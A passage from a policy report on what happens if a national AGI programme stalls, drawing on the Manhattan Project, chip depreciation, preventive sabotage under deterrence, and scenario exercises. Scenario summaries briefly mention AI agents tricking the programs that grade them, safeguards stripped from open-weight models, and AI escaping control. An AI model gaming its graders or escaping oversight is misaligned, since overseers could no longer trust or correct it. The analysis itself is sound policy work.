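### The Manhattan Project after 1944

The Manhattan Project shows how easily a programme can outlast its original reason. The United States built the atomic bomb largely because it feared that Germany would build one first. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, an intelligence unit that followed the Allied armies through Europe, captured the papers of the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and was not close to having one.

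The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory the following month, saying the work no longer had a purpose for him. Almost everyone else stayed, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945. By then the aim was to end the war with Japan, and some officials also expected the bomb to strengthen the American position against the Soviet Union.

Roosevelt and Churchill had already agreed in September 1944 that they might use the bomb against Japan, so the new aim was not entirely an excuse made up after the discovery. Continuing was also cheap compared with starting. The number of workers had peaked at about 129,000 in June 1944, and by the end of the year the large factories for bomb material were largely in place. Stopping then would have saved only part of the cost and given up a weapon that looked increasingly likely to work.

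Politics also mattered. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed the American war economy, warned Roosevelt that the cost of the Manhattan Project was approaching $2 billion and that success was not certain. He wrote that Congress had cooperated in secret hearings but would investigate relentlessly after the war if the project failed. He recommended an impartial review by outside scientists, but the project's leaders saw no need for one. Secrecy had protected them from criticism during the war but would make a failure look worse afterwards, so they had a strong personal interest in finishing.

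The discovery in Strasbourg disproved a belief about the rival, but it did not show that a bomb was infeasible. The closest parallel in AI would be if the United States founded a programme to beat China and US intelligence agencies then learned that China was not trying to build AGI for dominance. The Manhattan Project suggests that such a discovery would not stop the work if the technology was advancing and the government could see another use for it.

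### Kinds of redirection

A sponsor can change a programme's direction in several ways, and an announcement may not show which it has chosen.

A programme that narrows its aim keeps working on the same problem but attempts less. The Strategic Defense Initiative was first meant to stop a massive Soviet attack, and later only a small attack. An AI programme would make a similar change if it settled for keeping level with its rivals, and its sponsor could avoid saying that anything had failed.

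When a programme takes on a new mission, its people and equipment move to a different problem, as when DARPA's managers turned from machine intelligence to fast computers for science. The budget is a better sign of this change than the founding documents, which may stay in force for years afterwards.

A programme can come to benefit new users, as when the Manhattan Project's reactor at Oak Ridge began supplying radioactive isotopes to hospitals and universities in August 1946. But a transfer to a new owner is poor evidence that a programme's mission has changed. The Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian body, took over the project's laboratories and factories in January 1947 and went on making bombs.

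Sometimes a programme changes little except its name. In May 2003, after public criticism, DARPA renamed its Total Information Awareness programme Terrorism Information Awareness, but the work stayed much the same. The programme aimed to search enormous collections of records for signs of terrorist plots. Congress still cut off most of its money that autumn, but journalists later reported that parts of it had moved to the National Security Agency.

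### What an AI programme would leave behind

How a state redirects an AI programme depends partly on which of the programme's assets still have value. Some would last for decades, while others would lose most of their value within a year or two.

| Asset | Ease of reuse | How fast it loses value |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | High for AI, lower for some scientific simulation | About half in under three years |
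| Power supply | High, if it connects to the grid | Over decades |
| Models | High, unless they contain secrets | In months while others advance |
| Data | High for related tasks | Slowly for science, quickly for cyber and military work |
| Staff | Very high | As soon as people leave |
| Security organisation | High for other secret work, low for open work | Slowly, while someone pays for it |

Chips would be the largest purchase. In 2025, Alphabet wrote off its servers over six years, Meta over five and a half, and Amazon over five for some of its equipment. Amazon had just cut that figure from six, citing faster progress in AI. The investor Michael Burry argued in November 2025 that such periods were too long, because new generations of AI chips arrive every two or three years. The companies have a motive to choose long periods, which raise their reported profits, but an old chip does not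 become useless when a better one appears.

Berg and Ho assume that each dollar buys 30 per cent more computing every year. At that rate, replacing a chip's computing capacity would cost 46 per cent of the chip's original price after three years, 27 per cent after five and 21 per cent after six. Writing the chip off evenly over six years would leave 50 per cent of its price on the books after three years and 17 per cent after five, so on this rough check the accounts are not obviously unreasonable. If computing per dollar improved by 60 per cent a year instead, the replacement cost would fall to 24 per cent after three years.

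Chips also break. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that faults in processors or their memory interrupted a 54-day training run on 16,384 chips about 220 times. At that rate, roughly 9 per cent of the chips would have a serious fault each year, though technicians can repair some of them. Heavy training may wear chips out faster than lighter work does.

A chip can stop being worth the electricity it uses while it still works. Epoch AI has estimated that leading AI chips become about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, new chips can do more than five times as much computing as five-year-old ones with the same power. Where electricity is scarce, the owner of a data centre may therefore do better to replace working chips with new ones. The power supply then becomes more valuable than the old chips, and a city or a factory could also use it.

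Some AI chips suit science better than others. Many physical simulations, including those of nuclear weapons and the climate, need very precise arithmetic, while AI can use less precise numbers. Nvidia's H100 can perform up to 67 trillion high-precision (64-bit) operations a second, but its later Blackwell Ultra chips perform fewer than two trillion. Programmers can work around part of this loss, and scientific work that uses AI avoids the problem.

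A programme might also have to find new uses for its chips when demand for them is weak. If AI as a whole had reached a plateau, private companies would be cutting back too, and tens of millions of second-hand chips would sell for little. Demand would still be strong if only the state's own programme had failed, so it could easily find buyers or other uses for the chips.

Models do not wear out, but they lose value as better ones replace them. Open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier and Chinese models about seven, so a model that stopped improving would soon have free competitors. If progress plateaued across the field, it would keep its value for much longer. Adapting a trained model to a new task usually costs far less than training it, so redirection is technically easy. But a model trained on secret documents may reveal them, so a government that wanted to give it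 to hospitals or schools might have to train a new one.

How long data stay useful depends on how fast their subject changes. Protein measurements stay accurate, while a list of software vulnerabilities goes out of date as companies fix them. Chessen and Martell want a national AI effort to collect data from robots and detailed records of how experts solve real problems. Such data would be useful whether or not the effort reached AGI, so they are among the safer investments for a sponsor unsure of its premise.

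A programme's researchers are its most adaptable asset and the easiest to lose. Companies can hire the best of them within weeks of a budget cut, and those researchers leave with much that they have never written down. The vetting offices, guards and secure sites stay as long as someone pays for them. They are useful for other secret work but get in the way of open work. After a few years of uncertainty, a programme could have lost its most talented researchers but kept its chips and its secrecy, which would push it towards intelligence and military work.

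### The likely new goals

Military and cyber work would require the least change to the programme. The defence ministry may already pay for it, the staff have clearances, and the programme's existing chips can run AI that looks for weaknesses in software. The state can also benefit from each improvement without overcoming every rival. The main problem would be that the gains may not last, since opponents repair their software and adopt similar tools.

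Turning a failed programme to science makes better use of its researchers but requires laboratories, experiments and open publication. In the United States, the Genesis Mission could take over the programme's computers and staff without a new institution. Publication would also let outsiders check the quality of the work, which they can't do when a programme is secret.

Domestic surveillance would be technically easy. Language models can already read and summarise far more messages and recordings than human analysts can, so a programme could turn to surveillance even if its models stopped improving. The government could then gain more power over its own citizens despite failing to gain power over its rivals. Total Information Awareness shows that a legislature can cut off an unpopular programme but may be unable to stop its tools from moving to a more secretive agency.

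The most ambitious change is to turn a programme towards spreading AI through the economy. Chessen and Martell propose AI education for the whole population, shared tools for each industry, and local offices to help small firms, like the offices that have long taught American farmers new methods. This work needs teachers and engineers who know particular businesses, and a frontier laboratory employs few such people.

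A secret military origin could also make the public suspicious. Chessen and Martell point to nuclear power, which they say has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years but lost public trust partly because people associated it with weapons. High construction costs also held nuclear power back, so the comparison may overstate the effect of its origins. The risk of suspicion is still a reason to put civilian work under a different organisation instead of renaming the old one.

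People who have just bought something may be reluctant to replace it with something better. In another of Arkes and Blumer's experiments, students imagined that their printing company had just spent $200,000 on either delivery trucks or a new press, and that a bankrupt competitor then offered them an excellent press for $10,000. Of those who had bought trucks, 77 per cent accepted the offer, compared with 53 per cent of those who had bought a press. A government with its own expensive model might similarly force ministries to use it even when a cheaper commercial one worked better.

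Defence against AI risks would suit much of the existing staff. They could test models for dangerous abilities, protect power grids and hospitals from AI-assisted attacks, and study how to keep AI under control. This work needs access to models near the frontier, so a sponsor could use it to justify continuing to build them. Whether the programme had really changed its goal would depend on how much of its computing went into testing and defence rather than into new and larger models.

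A redirected programme may have to serve several of these goals at once. Sebastian Mallaby argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* that American policymakers want to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that these aims partly conflict. A programme that tried to satisfy everyone could again end up with a goal so vague that no one could tell if it had failed.

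### Whether chasing AGI slows adoption

Some critics think governments should focus on adopting existing AI now, without waiting for an AGI programme to fail. In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (*Foreign Affairs*, September 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that the limits of current AI make superintelligence unlikely soon, and that by chasing it the United States is falling behind in putting existing AI to use. They want Washington to concentrate on rapid adoption in government and industry, as China does. Semafor's *Chasing AGI could backfire for US, experts say* (2025) describes China's approach as steady progress and widespread use, especially in robotics.

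Their doubts about the technology look weaker a year later, after the large gains in AI models in 2026, but their argument about adoption does not depend on those doubts. Firms and ministries have to reorganise their work, train their staff and clean up their records before they can use AI well, and a better model does little of this for them. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that AI's main effects will come from its gradual spread, not from a sudden breakthrough.

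Supporters of frontier research can reply that it produces the systems people adopt. Developers make many of their small, cheap models by distilling large ones, and the best models have become reliable enough for jobs that earlier ones could not do. A country that stopped frontier work to concentrate on adoption would depend for its next generation of tools on other countries, which might refuse to supply them.

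China's experience is a partial answer to this reply. Its developers lag behind the leaders, but the lag is short compared with the several years a hospital or factory needs to change how it works. But following the leaders depends on someone else being ahead, so it would stop working if every country tried it.

The reply is also a better defence of commercial laboratories than of a national programme for dominance. Companies sell their models, so their research reaches users within months. A secret programme would keep its best models to itself and take chips away from the firms that serve everyone else. The national training run that Berg and Ho describe would occupy its chips for 100 days. Its sponsor would consider that worthwhile if the run produced a decisive advantage. Otherwise, the country would have given up a great deal of useful computing for a model its own businesses might never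 be allowed to use.

Donovan fears that by the time superintelligence fails to appear, governments will already have moved money out of clean energy, education and climate monitoring to pursue it, and that these losses will be hard to reverse. A state can reassign its chips in an afternoon, but it may need years to rebuild a research team or a network of instruments that it closed to pay for them.

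## What a stalled programme does to rivals and to the world

A programme that cannot reach its aim can still start a war, because its rivals act on what they think it might achieve. A false 1958 report that the Soviet Union had a nuclear-powered bomber affected American politics. AI programmes may be even harder to judge. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate, so two governments may disagree about which is ahead.

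According to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), the case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage. Rivals who believe this too have a strong reason to stop the programme. A government that uses this argument to win funding from its legislature therefore adds to its rivals' fear, even if the assumption is false.

### The case for preventive sabotage

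In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state racing for dominance endangers all the others, because it might lose control of its AI or keep control and use it against them. They expect rivals to threaten sabotage, and call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that the threats range from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that capable states would probably make such threats anyway, and that stabilising measures could make them less dangerous.

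A simple condition shows how the argument applies to a programme with no chance of success. A rival gains from an attack if

s × q × L > C

Here s is the rival's estimate of the chance that the programme will succeed, q is the chance that an attack would stop it, L is the harm the rival would suffer if the programme succeeded, and C is the cost of attacking, including retaliation. The formula does not include the programme's true chance of success.

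Suppose L is 100. If covert sabotage costs 2 and works half the time, it is worthwhile once the rival thinks the programme is more than 4 per cent likely to succeed. If a missile strike costs 40 and works 80 per cent of the time, that threshold rises to 50 per cent. A rival is therefore much more likely to sabotage a stalled programme than to launch missiles at it, though sabotage could lead to a missile strike.

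*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives several reasons to doubt that states would go to war over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not end the rival's programme. Both China and the United States have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war over research that looks harmless. But the United States accepted such a risk in the Cuban missile crisis. A government might take that risk again if it could see that its rival's AI was improving itself rapidly.

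Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are among the writers who consider preventive conflict most likely, while Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, are among those who consider it least likely. According to the newsletter Import AI, a revised version of the latter paper finds that AI will make war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". This creates a dilemma for anyone who briefs governments, because warning leaders how powerful AI could become may also give them a reason to attack.

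### When the programme has secretly stalled

A stalled secret programme can look much like one close to success from outside, because both keep spending. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that MAIM depends on states observing each other's progress, and that this is harder than its proponents admit. Rivals could miss a real breakthrough or attack a programme that was no threat to them.

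Spying may reduce the second danger. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* says China could probably follow technical developments inside American projects, because American security is too weak to prevent it. China might then learn of a stall almost as soon as Washington did. IAPS adds that influential figures in China seem more likely than those in America to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so they may readily believe that an American programme has stalled. But an intelligence agency could mistake accurate reports of failure for deception, especially if it had already told its leaders that the programme was dangerous.

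Sabotage could also prolong a failing programme. Its managers could blame the sabotage for their lack of progress, and their government might not find out that the method was at fault. The government could even take the attack as evidence that its aim was reachable, since a rival had considered the programme worth stopping.

Better defences can make an attack more dangerous without making it impossible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects become very hard to sabotage by cyber or other covert means, deterrence will depend on threats of missile attack. If a stalled programme had hardened its data centres against covert sabotage while it still expected to succeed, an anxious rival would have only violent options left.

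### Whether the leaders should reveal the stall

Revealing the stall could remove the reason for an attack and let both sides spend less. But the leaders could lose their bargaining power, budget and best researchers. Allies who had expected protection from the programme might seek it elsewhere. The rival would learn which methods had failed, which could save it years of work. If its own programme was advancing, it would also know that it was ahead.

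The rival also might not believe an announcement that the programme had stalled, because a government close to success would have good reason to pretend that it had. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the programme is about to succeed. Suppose it also thinks that a government close to success would announce a stall 80 per cent of the time, while a government whose programme had really stalled would do so only 40 per cent of the time, because admitting it would be embarrassing. By Bayes' rule, the announcement raises the rival's estimate of the chance that the programme is about to succeed from 30 to 46 per cent, so even an honest announcement would make the rival more afraid.

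Actions are more convincing evidence of a stall when they would harm a programme that was succeeding. The state could give most of its chips to universities, publish its methods or let the rival's inspectors into its data centres. Suppose a government close to success would give up its chips only 5 per cent of the time, and a stalled one 40 per cent of the time. When the state gives up its chips, the rival's estimate of the chance that the programme is close to success falls from 30 to 5 per cent. In the earlier example, that is far too low to justify a missile strike but just high enough to justify covert sabotage.

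Inspectors could count the chips in a building, but they could not prove that a state had no copy of a better model elsewhere. A state would also be reluctant to give up its chips while its rival kept its own, so the two sides would probably have to act together.

If a state AI programme exaggerated its progress for years and then admitted that it had stalled, rivals could refuse to believe it. The United States did not believe Iraq when it declared in December 2002 that it had no banned weapons, although UN inspectors were in the country and had found no stockpiles. Iraq had deceived inspectors before, which made its denials less credible, and Washington had other motives for war. After the American-led invasion of 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991, but that Saddam Hussein had wanted to keep Iran uncertain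 about what he had.

### Scenario exercises

Several groups have imagined what the world would look like if AI progress slowed. They disagree about whether the rivalry between states would fade.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about fast progress. In its model, superpowers fund a race to superintelligence without an international agreement to prevent dangerous development. The race ends when one side wins a decisive strategic advantage, people lose control of the AI, or a state that has fallen behind attacks the leader. The attack is likely if AI research is predictable or easy to observe, because the follower can see that it is about to lose. Under MAIM, visibility is a condition for stable deterrence, but in this model it can trigger a war. On both views, visibility makes an attack on a stalled programme less likely, because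 a rival that could see the stall would have little reason to attack.

If progress levels off before AI can automate AI research, Amadori and colleagues think the future becomes harder to predict, because access to the best AI no longer determines almost everything. They model this case in less detail, but list three dangers:

- Weaker AI could still produce disruptive weapons, including some that undermine nuclear deterrence.
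- Automation could concentrate power in very few hands.
- Persuasive AI could manipulate people on a large scale.

Because of the first danger, a decisive advantage might still be possible if general AI plateaued, since a narrow system might be enough to find a rival's missiles. The other two dangers would affect some countries more than others. Middle powers, which are too small to compete in the race, would lose diplomatic leverage if foreign companies automated much of their economies. Democracies would be especially vulnerable to mass manipulation.

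*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, describes a slowdown year by year. In its "Plateau" scenario, developers run short of good data, AI agents learn to trick the programs that grade them, and investors lose interest. By late 2026 progress has flattened, and defence analysts no longer expect AI to give anyone a decisive military edge. In 2027 a company called FrontierAI makes a last attempt, with five times more compute than any public model has used.

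The story then has two endings. In "A bright winter", the new model is only slightly better. AI shares crash and start-ups close, but people keep using existing tools, and investors cautiously return in 2028. In "Decentralised mayhem", the attempt works. A competitor matches the new model within four months and publishes the weights, and by December 2027 a group of researchers has removed the safeguards. Criminals use the resulting agents to hack companies and local governments, and thousands of American servers are compromised. Governments are unprepared because they mistook a temporary stall for a permanent one and stopped worrying about AI.

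AI progress slows after 2028 in two of the British Government Office for Science's five scenarios for 2030, "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier". AI is about equally capable in both, but "Open Frontier" is much more dangerous because powerful open-weight models are widely available.

| Scenario | Why progress slows | Relations between states | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bright winter | Shortage of data, then of money | Talk of an AI arms race fades | Investors lose heavily |
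| Decentralised mayhem | The same, until a breakthrough in 2027 | Cyberattacks damage relations | Mass hacking and disinformation |
| Slow Burn | Limits of compute, data and current designs | Competition continues and China gains ground | A market correction and widespread synthetic media |
| Open Frontier | Conflict disrupts the supply of chips | American and Chinese blocs, with high tension | Cyber offence outpaces defence, and some AI escapes control |

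*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, *Foreign Affairs*, January 2026) sorts strategies across eight possible worlds. Jake Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025. The eight worlds come from combining two possible answers to each of three questions: whether AI reaches superintelligence or hits limits for a long period, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing to the frontier.

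Sullivan and Feldman suggest that the United States might need a new Manhattan Project in only one of these worlds, the one where superintelligence is achievable, copying is difficult and China is racing. If China is not racing, they think a wartime mobilisation is probably unnecessary. If copying is easy, a single national champion adds little security, because rivals will soon have whatever it builds.

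Four of the worlds have no superintelligence. If copying is hard and China races, the United States and China compete for a long time in research and adoption. If China does not race, the United States has a comfortable lead and can concentrate on safety and public benefit. If copying is easy, the contest is over whose systems the rest of the world uses. In that case, if China races, secrecy brings little benefit, and Washington might do better to publish safe versions of its models. If China does not race, AI resembles earlier technologies such as 5G, and the security case for public spending is weaker.

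The first two axes roughly match the capability and lead claims, but no axis covers conversion. Sullivan and Feldman accept that even a narrow lead in superintelligence could be decisive, and they do not separately consider a world where nuclear deterrence survives superintelligence. That world could be one of the most dangerous for a failed programme, because the programme's AI would be powerful enough to frighten rivals but not to disarm them.

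All four exercises expect AI to remain important after a slowdown, and most expect the spread of existing systems to matter more. They differ most on relations between states. In CFG's first ending the arms race fades, while in both British scenarios it continues. Sullivan and Feldman treat Chinese strategy as a separate uncertainty, so their framework allows for a race during a plateau.

Very little of this rests on measurement. CFG relied on desk research and consultation with experts, and says its scenarios' positions on its two axes are approximate. The Government Office for Science used METR's time horizons as one source, but derived its scenarios from expert workshops and assigns them no likelihoods. For the original 2023 set, its team reduced 32 combinations of uncertainties to 13, and experts then voted for the final five. Agreement between the exercises is weak evidence, because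 they drew on much of the same research and opinion.

CFG's dates for this scenario have already proved wrong. It published its scenarios in July 2025, and by November 2026 AI capability was still rising, companies were planning record investment and American leaders still spoke of an AI race. The mechanism the scenario describes could still operate later.

### What a halt in spending would do

The sums at risk are now large enough to affect the whole economy. Capital spending by the largest technology companies more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, according to the Government Office for Science. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* reports a further planned increase of 77 per cent, from $410 billion to $725 billion. That is about 2.4 per cent of American GDP, which Berg and Ho's calculations imply is roughly $30.5 trillion.

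If the four companies returned to their 2025 level of spending, they would spend $315 billion less, or about 1 per cent of American GDP. The direct loss of American output would be smaller, because many of the chips are imported and some of the data centres are abroad. If half of the cut fell outside the United States, the direct loss would be about half a per cent of GDP.

Falling share prices could double the damage. If American households lost $5 trillion of wealth and cut spending by 3 cents for each dollar lost, their spending would fall by $150 billion a year, another half per cent of GDP. These figures are illustrative, not a forecast. Lenders to data-centre builders and power companies could also suffer losses and lend less to everyone else.

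Closing a state programme would have a smaller effect by itself, because even an Apollo-sized programme of $244 billion a year would spend only a third as much as the four companies plan to. The danger is greater if the whole field has reached a plateau, because the government might have been buying chips that private firms no longer wanted. Those purchases would have hidden the market's weakness and made the eventual fall larger.

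In "Slow Burn", a Government Office for Science scenario, the market corrects in 2028. Credit tightens, British business investment falls and many start-ups collapse, but large technology companies survive and Britain avoids a recession. By 2030 the market has mostly recovered. "Open Frontier" also has a correction, but there cheap open-weight models cause it by undercutting the leading developers. A crash in AI shares would therefore not by itself show that the technology had stalled. Sullivan and Feldman also warn that investors may declare a bubble too early, or keep spending long after the technology has matured.

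CFG compares its bright winter to the dot-com bust. The Nasdaq fell by almost 80 per cent between March 2000 and October 2002, yet the American recession of 2001 lasted only eight months and the internet continued to spread. This precedent is reassuring for the economy as a whole, but not for investors. It is also no guide to a crash that coincides with a military crisis over Taiwan, where many of the world's advanced chips are made.

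A halt could also change the balance of power between states. In "Slow Burn", developers turn from better models to products and industrial construction, which favours China because of its capacity in energy and manufacturing. In both British scenarios, companies cut safety research as investment falls. A state that abandons its bid for dominance could therefore face a stronger rival and have less knowledge of how to control existing AI.

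### Policies for either case

Several analysts have looked for policies that do not depend on knowing whether the aim is reachable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. Their goal is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave future leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

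RAND (2026) argues that resilience has economic value because a country's benefit from AI is what remains after the costs of accidents, misuse and social disruption. A country that manages these risks well can therefore gain more from the same technology. RAND also distinguishes five AI races, and a country could lose the race to develop AGI and still do well in the others, such as military use and adoption in the economy.

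Sullivan and Feldman suggest choosing the most likely world and checking each policy against it, then asking which policies would also work in the other worlds and which could be reversed. They expect chips, energy, research, skilled people and allies to be valuable in most of their worlds. Export controls are less reliable because they slow a rival when copying is hard, but when copying is easy they may achieve little and could even hinder the spread of American systems.

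Advocates of a national project can object that a policy that works in every case may not be the best on average. Suppose a cautious policy is worth 20 whether or not the aim is reachable, while racing is worth 100 if it is and −10 if it is not. Racing is then better if the aim has more than a 27 per cent chance of being reachable. If racing also adds an expected loss of 20 from war or loss of control, the threshold rises to 45 per cent. With or without that added loss, someone who puts the chance at 14 per cent should prefer caution and someone who puts it at 57 per cent should prefer to race, to use the report's earlier illustrative estimates.

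An agreement to stop could also limit the danger. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium has little political room now, but see signs that this is changing. A state whose programme had secretly stalled would gain much from a moratorium, since it would give up little and could stop its rival. The rival might therefore take an offer of one as a sign of weakness and refuse. Both sides would need a way to verify the agreement, and a ban broad enough to be reliable could also restrict useful research.

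*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive attack. Assurance would help most if a stall were secret, because the leaders could then credibly show that they were not about to succeed. But states have to build such arrangements early, because a government that first invites inspectors after its programme has stalled will look as if it has something to hide.

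Resilience can also conflict with deterrence by sabotage. Stronger protection for data centres keeps thieves and terrorists out whether or not the programme can succeed, but it can also leave an anxious rival with only violent options. Governments that harden their data centres therefore have more reason to let rivals see what they are doing there.
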